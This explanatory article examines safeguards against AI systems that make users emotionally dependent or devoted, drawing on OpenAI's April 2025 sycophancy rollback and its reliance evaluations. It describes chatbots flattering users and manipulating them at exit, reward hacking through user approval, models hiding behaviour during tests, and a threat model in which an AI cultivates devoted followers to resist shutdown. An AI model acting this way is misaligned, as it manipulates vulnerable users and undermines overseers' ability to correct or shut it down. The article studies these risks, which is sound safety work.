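# Safeguards against AI systems that make users emotionally dependent or devoted

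## Emotional dependence, devotion and a deliberately built following

Safeguards against emotional dependence on AI are the company rules, pre-release tests, monitoring tools and laws meant to keep people from becoming harmfully attached to chatbots. Most date from 2025 or later, but the attachment goes back at least to the 1960s, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by following fixed rules. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) retell the story in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* to show that people can respond socially even to a simple program.

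The scale has changed. A companion chatbot is a conversational AI that can keep up a social or emotional relationship with its user, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose, though legal definitions vary. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reports that the companion app Character.AI has 28 million active users and its rival Replika has 2.5 million, and cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72% had tried an AI companion at least once. In research that he reviews, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose assistant, ranked it below every human relationship. This difference could come from the products or from the kinds of people who choose them.

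### How training, memory and persona make a relationship possible

A chatbot's manner comes largely from its training. The developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text from a huge body of human writing, then adjusts it on examples of good answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. The model writes responses to a prompt, the developer's system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Each source of scores is a reward signal. OpenAI combines many of these signals, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight it gives each one affects how the model turns out.

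People often like to hear that they are right, and OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback, such as thumbs-up clicks, can favour more agreeable responses. A model rewarded for approval may therefore become sycophantic even if nobody intends it. Sycophancy is a tendency to flatter, agree with or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their own interests.

A relationship takes more than pleasant answers, though. Kirk and colleagues borrow three features from the social psychology of human relationships: each party's behaviour affects the other, past exchanges influence later ones, and the relationship would lose its character if either party were replaced. In early 2025, they thought most chatbots still fell short because each conversation typically started afresh. That is now out of date, because current systems draw on conversation histories and external memory, as Nguyen, Li and colleagues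 (2026) note in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, and can bring up what a user said last month.

Memory also helps keep a persona consistent. A persona is the character that a language model presents in a conversation. One model can present many personas, and a persona can shift during a conversation, but developers can train or instruct a model to keep to one, and users do the same. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, includes a user who writes about a husband named Aiden. Aiden is a persona on Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose assistant. The user is attached to Aiden, and Claude's standard manner, if anything, interferes with that attachment.

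### From reliance to a following

Emotional reliance means turning to an AI for emotional support and help managing one's feelings. It is not harmful in itself. The young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of people with AI partners, were relieved that they could meet their emotional needs without burdening friends or family.

Under a definition that follows Nguyen and colleagues, reliance becomes emotional overreliance when it is compulsive, shuts out other people, or damages the user's own judgment. The amount of use does not determine whether someone is overreliant. Kirk and colleagues quote a 2023 account by a blogger who did not want to fall in love with a chatbot, but who talked to one for hours without breaks, felt the beginnings of an addiction, and fell in love.

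Devotion is attachment strong enough that users will act for the AI's benefit, even to their own or others' detriment. It differs from overreliance, in which users depend on the chatbot for comfort. De Freitas offers a basis for this difference in attachment theory, which separates the system that moves people to seek comfort from the caregiving system, which moves them to protect someone who seems distressed. A companion whose messages express needs and hurt feelings can engage both. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research documenting users who put a chatbot's needs before their own, a mild form of devotion. A user who paid for servers to keep a companion running against its developer's wishes would be a stronger case.

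A deliberately built following is a group of devoted users whom an AI system has cultivated because their loyalty serves one of its aims. The clearest example is a fictional AI in *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a forum post about AI risk. The AI, nicknamed Toddler Shoggoth, can run properly only in one large datacentre and fears being switched off. It spreads a layered message, offering enthusiasts something close to a religion, promising more sceptical people economic renewal, and hinting to the shrewdest that they cannot win and may as well join. Even a million devoted users would not count as such a following if their loyalty served only a company's subscription revenue.

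### Where attachment comes from

Some users seek out emotional attachment to an AI. Participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* stayed with their AI companions because the companions were always available and asked little of them. Over time, participants included the companions in everyday activities and imagined a future together. Many felt ashamed of the relationship but continued it. The user who made Claude a husband went further, steering a general assistant into a role its maker had not offered.

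In other cases the company's incentives produce the attachment. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points out that companies gain from products users enjoy, and that making a chatbot agreeable or flattering is one way to make it enjoyable. Companion apps typically earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. One companion's farewell message read "I exist solely for you, remember?" Such tactics significantly increased engagement in a sample of the general population. Kirk and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive asking, of a companion that is always there and never criticises, "how can you not fall in love with that?"

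Incentives can also produce attachment that nobody planned. Kirk and colleagues use the term "social reward hacking" for an AI's use of social cues to shape what users want and believe in ways that increase its short-term reward (longer conversations, more disclosure, better ratings) but harm users' long-term well-being. They note that this behaviour can emerge as a by-product of training, and that it looks the same as what a profit-seeking company would engineer on purpose. In both cases the developer chose the reward, so the attachment counts as a result of company incentives. The same would apply if a company deliberately used its chatbot to cultivate political support for itself, because the aim would still be the company's.

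The remaining possibility is that the system pursues attachment for an end of its own. An end here means an outcome that the system's behaviour keeps steering towards when circumstances change, which requires no consciousness or desire. There seems to be no agreed test for such an end. Flattery, declarations of love and pleas not to leave are very weak evidence, since a user's prompting or a commercial reward would also produce them. Even a plea against deletion may be role-play or imitation of science fiction in the training data. Useful evidence has to come from situations in which the competing explanations predict different behaviour.

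A system trained for revenue would probably try hardest to win over people likely to keep paying. A system with an aim of its own would probably focus on people who could help it, such as an engineer with access to its servers or a journalist with an audience, even if they pay nothing. What a system asks of loyal users could also be evidence of such an aim. Requests to save a copy of the persona, to campaign against a model's retirement or to keep something from the developer would suggest one if they recurred across many users who had never raised the subject.

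If a developer penalises this behaviour in training and it then disappears in tests but continues in ordinary use, that would suggest the model can tell when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and has some reason to hide the behaviour. A leftover habit from training would more likely appear in both settings. The reasoning that many models write out before they answer, or measurements of their internal activity, might also reveal a plan directly. The most convincing evidence would probably come from an experiment that varied what the model stood to gain. Researchers could tell some copies of a model that a decision on its shutdown was coming, tell other copies nothing, and count how often each group tried to win the user over. If the copies that knew about the decision did so more often, without being instructed to, the difference would be hard to attribute to the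 company's revenue or the user's wishes.

### Why followers might be useful to an AI system

One argument that an AI system would have a use for followers is that it lacks a body. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could be dangerous without bodies, in part by recruiting human allies. The allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names. Because the property would officially belong to people, the authorities would find it hard to detect and respond to activity there. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that a rogue AI would depend on human industry for its energy and hardware.

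Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the same point in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Fortune (2026) reported on that January. He doubts that effective control requires a physical presence, since people already do a great deal for others they have never met. The premise that an AI would need human help is fairly secure for now, but it weakens as robots improve, and both Karnofsky and Amodei mention robots as an alternative.

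The next premise is that loyal people may act without payment and may resist the system's shutdown. This goes beyond Karnofsky, whose list of recruiting methods consists of manipulation, deception, threats and promises of good treatment once the AIs are in charge. The support comes from research on AI companions. De Freitas recounts that when Replika removed erotic role-play from its app, users responded with sadness and signs of poor mental health, and those who regarded the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to long for its earlier version. Kirk and colleagues connect such reactions to corrigibility, the principle that people should be able to modify or shut down an AI system without resistance. Strong emotions among users can in effect prevent a shutdown even when the system does nothing to prevent it. However, grief does not show that users would make real personal sacrifices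 for a system, and there is less evidence that they would.

The argument also depends on an AI being able to win loyal followers, which persuasion at scale might make possible. The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) support the claim that AI is skilled at persuasion, and AI already reaches a large audience. Georgetown Law cites OpenAI's estimate from spring 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raises the possibility that an AI would build trust with a person well before it began to manipulate them. Amodei asks whether powerful AIs could invent a new religion and convert millions of people to it, but he places this among the indirect effects of AI, which might go wrong even if no system set out to attack anyone. Winning lasting loyalty is also much harder than changing someone's mind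 in one conversation, although Kirk and colleagues suspect that studies of single exchanges understate the influence that a long relationship gives.

All of this assumes a system with an aim that followers would serve. Karnofsky explicitly sets motives aside and asks only whether AIs that set out to defeat humanity could do it. Amodei rejects the view that training inevitably produces systems that seek power, because he thinks it treats a vague conceptual argument as proof. But he finds it plausible that some models will develop persistent and destructive behaviour, and suggests that a tendency to seek power could be part of a model's persona rather than a result of strategic reasoning. Whether a system would have such an aim is the least certain part of the argument, and the evidence described above would bear on it.

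Even if every premise holds, an AI system could pay people instead of winning their devotion. For errands, this objection seems right. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an AI agent with credit card details and access to a labour-hire platform can pay for human services, and fall back on persuasion if it has to. Amodei concedes in a footnote that AIs can "manipulate (or simply pay)" large numbers of people. Someone who installs a server or collects a parcel does not need to be devoted to the customer, or know that the customer is a machine. Contractors also attract less attention than a crowd of devotees.

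The reply is that a system might need more than errands. A bank or developer can freeze the account it uses to pay contractors, and a deceived helper may stop on learning the truth. Neither has much reason to object when the system goes offline. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* centres on this last point. It argues that an AI that could not safely seize physical power would try to make its shutdown unwelcome to as many people as possible, well beyond those able to shut it down. Sincere opposition from that many people is difficult to buy, especially in secret.

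The post bases this on two strong assumptions: there will be a long period in which AI can influence crowds but cannot secure its own hardware, and the most capable systems will sit in a few datacentres. It also describes its conclusions as very uncertain and gives no source for its claim that 25 to 30 percent of the public readily takes up fanatical beliefs. The objection still leaves a narrower argument, that followers are worth having mainly as protection. A safeguard would then need to detect users who are starting to treat any change to a model as an attack on someone they love. But users who sought out their attachment, without encouragement from any scheming system, can react in the same way.

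### Four questions for every safeguard

What a safeguard can do depends on what it measures, whom it covers and what triggers it. It might score the model's replies, look for signs of distress or compulsion in the user, or read the model's internal activity. A reply that looks harmless on its own can still be part of a harmful pattern. A rule for minors leaves out adults, and a rule for companion apps may leave out someone who treats a general assistant as a husband. The trigger might be the launch of a new model, a single alarming message, or a pattern that takes months to appear.

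The last question is whether the safeguard can distinguish attachment that a system has cultivated for its own ends from attachment that the user sought. Most safeguards address harm that arises by accident or from commercial incentives, and they can do that well without drawing this distinction. But a safeguard that responds only to users' distress will miss a following whose members are happy.

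## OpenAI's withdrawal of a sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users so heavily. The company later explained which checks it had run and why they had failed, and the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees about this and related events. Neither account suggests that the model had a goal that users' loyalty would advance. The case shows how the ordinary release process handled a model that was too good at pleasing people.

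### The rollout and the rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

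OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April, staff made a partial fix by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that system prompts are easy to edit but affect a model's answers less than further training does. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid disrupting the service.

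### The change in training

OpenAI typically builds an update by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

One of the changes was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Such a signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

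A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the system averages the two signals equally, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.65, and training makes replies like it more common. The flattering reply scores higher whenever user approval carries more than 37.5% of the weight.

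The company's explanation changed somewhat over the week. OpenAI first said, in a short statement titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. In its longer account of 2 May, it blamed several changes and added that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries gave a simpler explanation, that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. These accounts are compatible, but OpenAI describes no experiment in which it retrained the model without the thumbs signal, so it is uncertain how much that signal contributed.

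Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". This fairly describes failed training, though it does not imply that the system had a goal of its own.

### What each check showed

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model's responses to fixed sets of prompts. These covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy, although the risk was already known. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but says their work had not yet become part of the release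 process.

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested how the model answered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. For frontier models, it checked whether they helped with cyberattacks or biological weapons and had people attack them to find weaknesses. It had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used these more to track progress than to block a release. The update could pass all these tests and still be sycophantic, because praising a user's poor business plan, for example, involves neither a malicious user nor a weapon.

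Before each launch, OpenAI has experienced model designers spend time with the candidate model, an exercise it calls a "vibe check". Some of them said that this model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Employees interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries recall a more specific objection. They said that before the launch, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that the candidate was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users too much, and opened a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy.

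OpenAI based its decision to launch the update on A/B tests. Engineers had made many versions and narrowed them to a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. OpenAI then gave those versions to a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back the next day. By then, this return rate had become an important measure at the company. OpenAI launched HH despite the testers' unease.

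The A/B tests were a poor check for sycophancy because they partly repeated the training. Training had rewarded the model for responses that earned a thumbs-up, and the tests then counted thumbs-ups. If that reward favoured flattery, a more flattering model would also score better in the tests. An independent test would have had to measure something that users' approval could not show, such as whether the praise was accurate.

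In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Adler agrees that OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy but asks what the tests would have shown. It is also unclear what OpenAI would have done with a bad score. A score is harder to dismiss than a tester's impression, but OpenAI would still have had to weigh it against an increase in users returning daily.

### The version OpenAI restored

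OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version it had released in late March. GG was sycophantic too. After HH's release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these updates included GG. OpenAI could have gone back to a still earlier version, but it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

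The rollback therefore returned hundreds of millions of people to a version that was still sycophantic, though less so. It fixed what users had complained about for everyone on the default model, including minors. It did not establish an acceptable level of sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test at the time for setting one.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it has shown since

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI committed itself to several changes:

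- It would formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block it. Indirect measurements or testers' judgment could be enough, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests more generally.
- Spot checks and interactive testing would count for more in the final decision.
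- Some updates would go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- It would better evaluate whether models followed the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise is the most important because OpenAI launched the April update despite a warning. The best public evidence on whether the company has kept these promises is in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

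OpenAI acted on its promise to measure sycophancy when it trained GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. It scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On an offline evaluation, where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI's system card does not state whether the evaluation used the same scoring method as training. If it did, some of the improvement could come from the model learning to avoid only what that method detects.

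A week after GPT-5's release, OpenAI made the model "warmer and friendlier" because users had found it too formal. It announced the change, as it had promised to, and said that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy", but gave no figures. Dataconomy's *GPT-5 is now friendlier than before* (2025) quotes the announcement.

Published sycophancy results then became hard to find. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) has none, although OpenAI described GPT-5.1 Instant as more conversational than its previous chat model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that model's August update, have no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may well still run the tests, but outsiders cannot tell from these cards whether flattery is rising or falling. Even the published results can be difficult to interpret. In *GPT-5.1 system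 card addendum*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison complained that OpenAI gave almost no detail about what its internal benchmarks test beyond the category names.

It is even harder to establish whether bad behaviour now blocks a launch. OpenAI publishes no system card for a candidate it quietly drops, so the cards alone would understate how often this happens. They do show that a worse score on a behavioural test does not always stop a release. By late 2025 the company had added emotional reliance to its pre-release tests, and GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.945 on that measure, down from 0.986 for the version it replaced. OpenAI released it and said it was investigating. The decision was defensible because the drop was small and the model still scored far above the August 2025 version, which had scored 0.688.

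The August 2026 update is a more serious case. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of the model's messages that complied with OpenAI's policy fell significantly, in the statistical sense, from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI released the model, noting that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. As in April 2025, it gave more weight to evidence from live use than to a warning from before the launch. But the later trials checked for harmful responses, while the trials of HH had measured what users liked. Scores on a test built from unusually hard cases can also fall without much effect on ordinary conversations. Even so, OpenAI had promised to block launches on indirect evidence even when live results looked good, and the card does not explain how large a decline would be enough to block one.

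OpenAI has since introduced alignment evaluations that can block a model, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It did this before making Astra models broadly available to its own staff as coding agents, because of the models' hacking abilities and capacity to act autonomously. This shows that OpenAI can make behaviour a condition of release, at least when it fears a cyberattack.

Commercial pressure also persisted. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily use is closely related to the measure on which HH had won.

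### A subtler model

The update was easy to catch because its flattery was crude. Users in the A/B tests liked it, but after launch, vocal users who found it absurd complained. An average over many users can look good even when some of them are disgusted, and people who enjoy praise have little reason to report it.

A model could give an honest opinion of the cereal cafe but also remember that its user is lonely, ask about the loneliness the next day, and gradually become the one the user turns to first. A test that scores individual responses for flattery might not detect a problem. Expert testers would probably find the model pleasant, and a few days of testing would not reproduce a relationship that takes months to form. In the A/B test, more people would come back. After launch, the people affected would be content, so there might be no public mockery to prompt a rollback.

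*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the GPT-5 release, argues that a model trained to avoid obvious sycophancy may learn to please users without their noticing, which would be more dangerous in the long run. It also grants that making the flattery subtler was a large improvement in the short term. This is an argument, not an experimental finding. GPT-5's lower sycophancy scores cannot settle it, because a model that flattered too subtly for the scorer to detect would score as low as an honest one.

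Altman described GG as sycophantic, yet it stayed in use for about a month and OpenAI then chose it to replace HH. The early warnings came in March, when Altman and other company leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into the messages, but OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries eventually found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though they do not attribute them all to one version.

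One of OpenAI's first remedies was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it used feedback. This should help with users who enjoy praise at first but later regret it, though it would do little about a devoted user, who may be satisfied for years. A more useful warning might be a rise in the daily return rate without a matching improvement in the accuracy or usefulness of the answers. OpenAI would then need to find out which users were returning and how the model was responding to them, because the return rate would be similar whether the attachment served the company's revenue or an aim of the system.

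## Developers' rules and tests for emotional reliance

When OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, its research on emotional reliance was not part of the release process. Six months later, the company had a written definition of unhealthy reliance, an estimate of how many users showed signs of it, and a test that became part of its standard checks on new models.

### What developers tell their models

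The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's rules for its models, describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool" for users and developers. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. This rule allows a long conversation if the user gains something from it.

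In October 2025 OpenAI made its rule on relationships more explicit, announcing in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that models should support and respect users' ties to other people. By the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI was also telling its models not to encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. With users OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18, a model should also refuse romantic role-play, avoid presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships, and point a struggling teenager towards parents, teachers or counsellors. The ban on romantic role-play applies only to minors, so an adult's AI partner would seem to break the rules only if it encouraged dependence or shut other people out.

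Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can simply provide it. Claude can also give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, but it should show that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion. A devoted user might well endorse their attachment on reflection. Anthropic partly addresses this by asking Claude to consider whether dependence is really in the person's interest, but that leaves a difficult judgment to the model.

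Attachment is much closer to the purpose of Replika, whose chief executive presents the companion as easy to fall in love with. A companion app could benefit commercially from a reply that left a user feeling he needed nobody else, even though that reply would break OpenAI's rule.

A written rule does not fully determine how a model behaves, however. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post from inside OpenAI, attributes models' behaviour partly to explicit design decisions and partly to how those decisions generalise, which can be unintended. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how closely models follow the Model Spec, using 596 short conversations that cover 225 of its clauses. GPT-5 Thinking, another OpenAI model, graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and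 GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The test averages fewer than three conversations per clause, and they are simple everyday requests, so it is a poor guide to how a model treats a lonely user, which OpenAI built a separate test to measure.

### How OpenAI defined and counted unhealthy reliance

OpenAI distinguishes healthy engagement from concerning patterns of use, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. This description of concerning use is close to emotional overreliance and does not cover ordinary comfort-seeking. It does not obviously cover devotion either, since a user could spend his free evenings campaigning to keep a model online without neglecting his job, family or friends.

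OpenAI expanded the definition into a detailed guide, which it calls a taxonomy, describing what such conversations look like and which replies are desirable or undesirable. It uses the guide both to train models and to track their performance. A high score therefore shows that a model has learned the guide, but not whether the guide is any good.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed to OpenAI's work on emotional reliance, suicide and severe mental illness. OpenAI's count includes anyone who wrote ideal replies, analysed and rated the replies of different models, or gave general advice. Some may therefore have both helped to define a good reply and judged the results. They were outside experts, but they worked with OpenAI rather than auditing it.

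Clinicians judging the same response agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether it was desirable. Even two people who each rejected half the responses at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians were only 42% to 54% of the way from that baseline to perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement is probably because the responses are hard to judge. For example, if a reply immediately brings up a lonely person's friends, one psychologist may consider it responsible while another sees it as a rebuff.

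OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users and 0.03% of messages showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Based on the company's spring 2025 estimate of 500 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 750,000 people.

Because the behaviour is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose 15 in every 10,000 users are unhealthily attached, and a detector catches 12 of them but also wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else, or about 50 people. It flags about 62 users, roughly four times the true number. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases, and that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve. A detector can also undercount by missing attached users who never say anything alarming.

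### What improved in October 2025

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October and reported three results for emotional reliance. The results are easy to confuse because they are based on different evidence and points of comparison.

| Evidence | Compared with | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' ratings of 507 responses in difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired responses |
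| Automated grading on more than 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | Compliance up from 50% to 97% |
| Estimate from recent ChatGPT traffic | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | About 80% fewer non-compliant responses |

The most striking rise is on a metric called "not_unsafe", which the August model passed 50.7% of the time and the October model 97.6%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that language models do the grading. A response passes if the grader finds nothing in it that OpenAI's policy on unhealthy dependence disallows. This is a minimum standard, so a dull or useless reply can also pass.

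The clinicians may have been stricter than the automated graders. If they had objected to 40 of every 100 GPT-4o responses, a 42% fall would mean they still objected to about 23 of every 100 from the new model. Their objection rate for the new model would match the graders' 2.4% only if they had objected to about 4% of GPT-4o's responses, which seems low for conversations chosen to be difficult. This comparison is rough because the two sets of conversations may have differed, but it is a reason not to treat 97% as the share of replies that a psychologist would approve of.

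The August model's 50% failure rate does not measure how often it mishandled attached users in everyday use, because OpenAI built the test around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. OpenAI describes the conversations as typically very long and seeded with bad replies from earlier models, so the model under test has to break a pattern already under way.

This selection also makes newer models look better than they are. If a developer collects the cases on which its current model does badly, a new model with just as many weaknesses in different places will score better. The estimate from ordinary traffic avoids this problem, so its 80% reduction is better evidence that something changed for users. However, the detector behind that figure is uncertain, and the reduction is only relative. OpenAI does not report how often the August model's replies to attached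 users were non-compliant.

### The scores since then

In November 2025, OpenAI published new scores in the system card for GPT-5.1. The August model scored 0.688, up from 0.507 in October. The model was the same, so the test conversations or the grading must have changed. The difference is more than four times the drop that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.1 Instant in the same card, so only scores within one card are worth comparing.

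GPT-5.1's results also showed that the offline test and live use can give different results. Its slower reasoning version, GPT-5.1 Thinking, did slightly worse than its predecessor on the offline test's difficult conversations. It did better in early trials with real users, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that improvement. GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than its predecessor on both, although the evidence from live use was weak.

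By 2026 OpenAI was using a more demanding test, described in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A simulated user, designed to be realistic but adversarial, talks with the model, and the conversation changes depending on the model's replies. The test scores every message from the model, rather than only the final response as the older test did, and reports the share that comply with policy. The scores below come from that card and from the August update to GPT-5.6.

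| Model | Emotional reliance score | Card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.857 | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.953 | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.985 | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.915 | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July version | 0.953 | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.987 | August 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | 0.989 | August 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 0.961 | August 2026 |
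| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | 0.965 | August 2026 |

The scores are high but have not improved steadily. GPT-5.5 failed on 8.5% of messages, more than five times as many as GPT-5.4 Thinking. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Luna replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. Sol failed on 3.9% of messages, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI considered the two largely comparable on reliance, and the trials with real users that it cited for self-harm also showed no increase in bad replies about reliance. On a separate reliance test for users under 18, Sol scored 0.921 and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.937, a difference that was not statistically significant.

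An average over messages can make a difference like this look smaller than it would feel to a user. If failures fell at random, a model that complied in 96.1% of messages would fail at least once in about 55% of conversations with 20 replies, compared with about 20% for a model that complied in 98.9%. Failures probably cluster in particular conversations, which would lower both numbers, and the simulated users are trying to provoke a bad reply. But one message telling a vulnerable person that nobody else understands him could matter more than the 19 acceptable messages around it.

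OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, in both the simulated conversations and the test for minors. It also renamed the metric "safe", though the meaning is much the same. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which followed later in September, also did better than their GPT-5.6 counterparts on the reliance test for minors.

All these results come from OpenAI, which wrote the policy, selected the difficult cases and arranged the grading. The company developed its evaluations with clinicians and uses them internally, so outsiders would find its scores hard to reproduce. Guo and Wolfe released their broader test for others to study, but it covers short exchanges and has no separate score for reliance. In a convincing outside check, clinicians who did not help write OpenAI's guide would read whole conversations without knowing which model had produced them.

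### Break reminders and rerouting

OpenAI also added safeguards outside the model itself. ChatGPT now suggests a break during long sessions and can switch a sensitive conversation to a safer model. Parents can manage how their children use it. The published tests generally exclude these measures because OpenAI wants to know how the model behaves without them. Users may therefore be somewhat better protected than the scores suggest.

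Break reminders are triggered by the length of a session, which is a crude sign of trouble. A novelist who spends an afternoon editing with ChatGPT would see a reminder, while a man who confides in it for 15 minutes every night, and in nobody else, might never see one. Rerouting responds to what the user and ChatGPT discuss, which is a better sign, but the system must first recognise the conversation as sensitive. This is easier when a user describes a crisis than when he is happy.

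A safeguard that combined evidence from many conversations would be better suited to attachment that develops slowly. OpenAI describes a similar feature for Astra, called safety context, which combines safety signals from a user's different conversations. The tests it reports with this feature cover self-harm and violence, where a longer history can reveal an intention that isn't apparent in a single conversation. A longer history can reveal emotional dependence in the same way.

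### A user who prefers the chatbot to his friends

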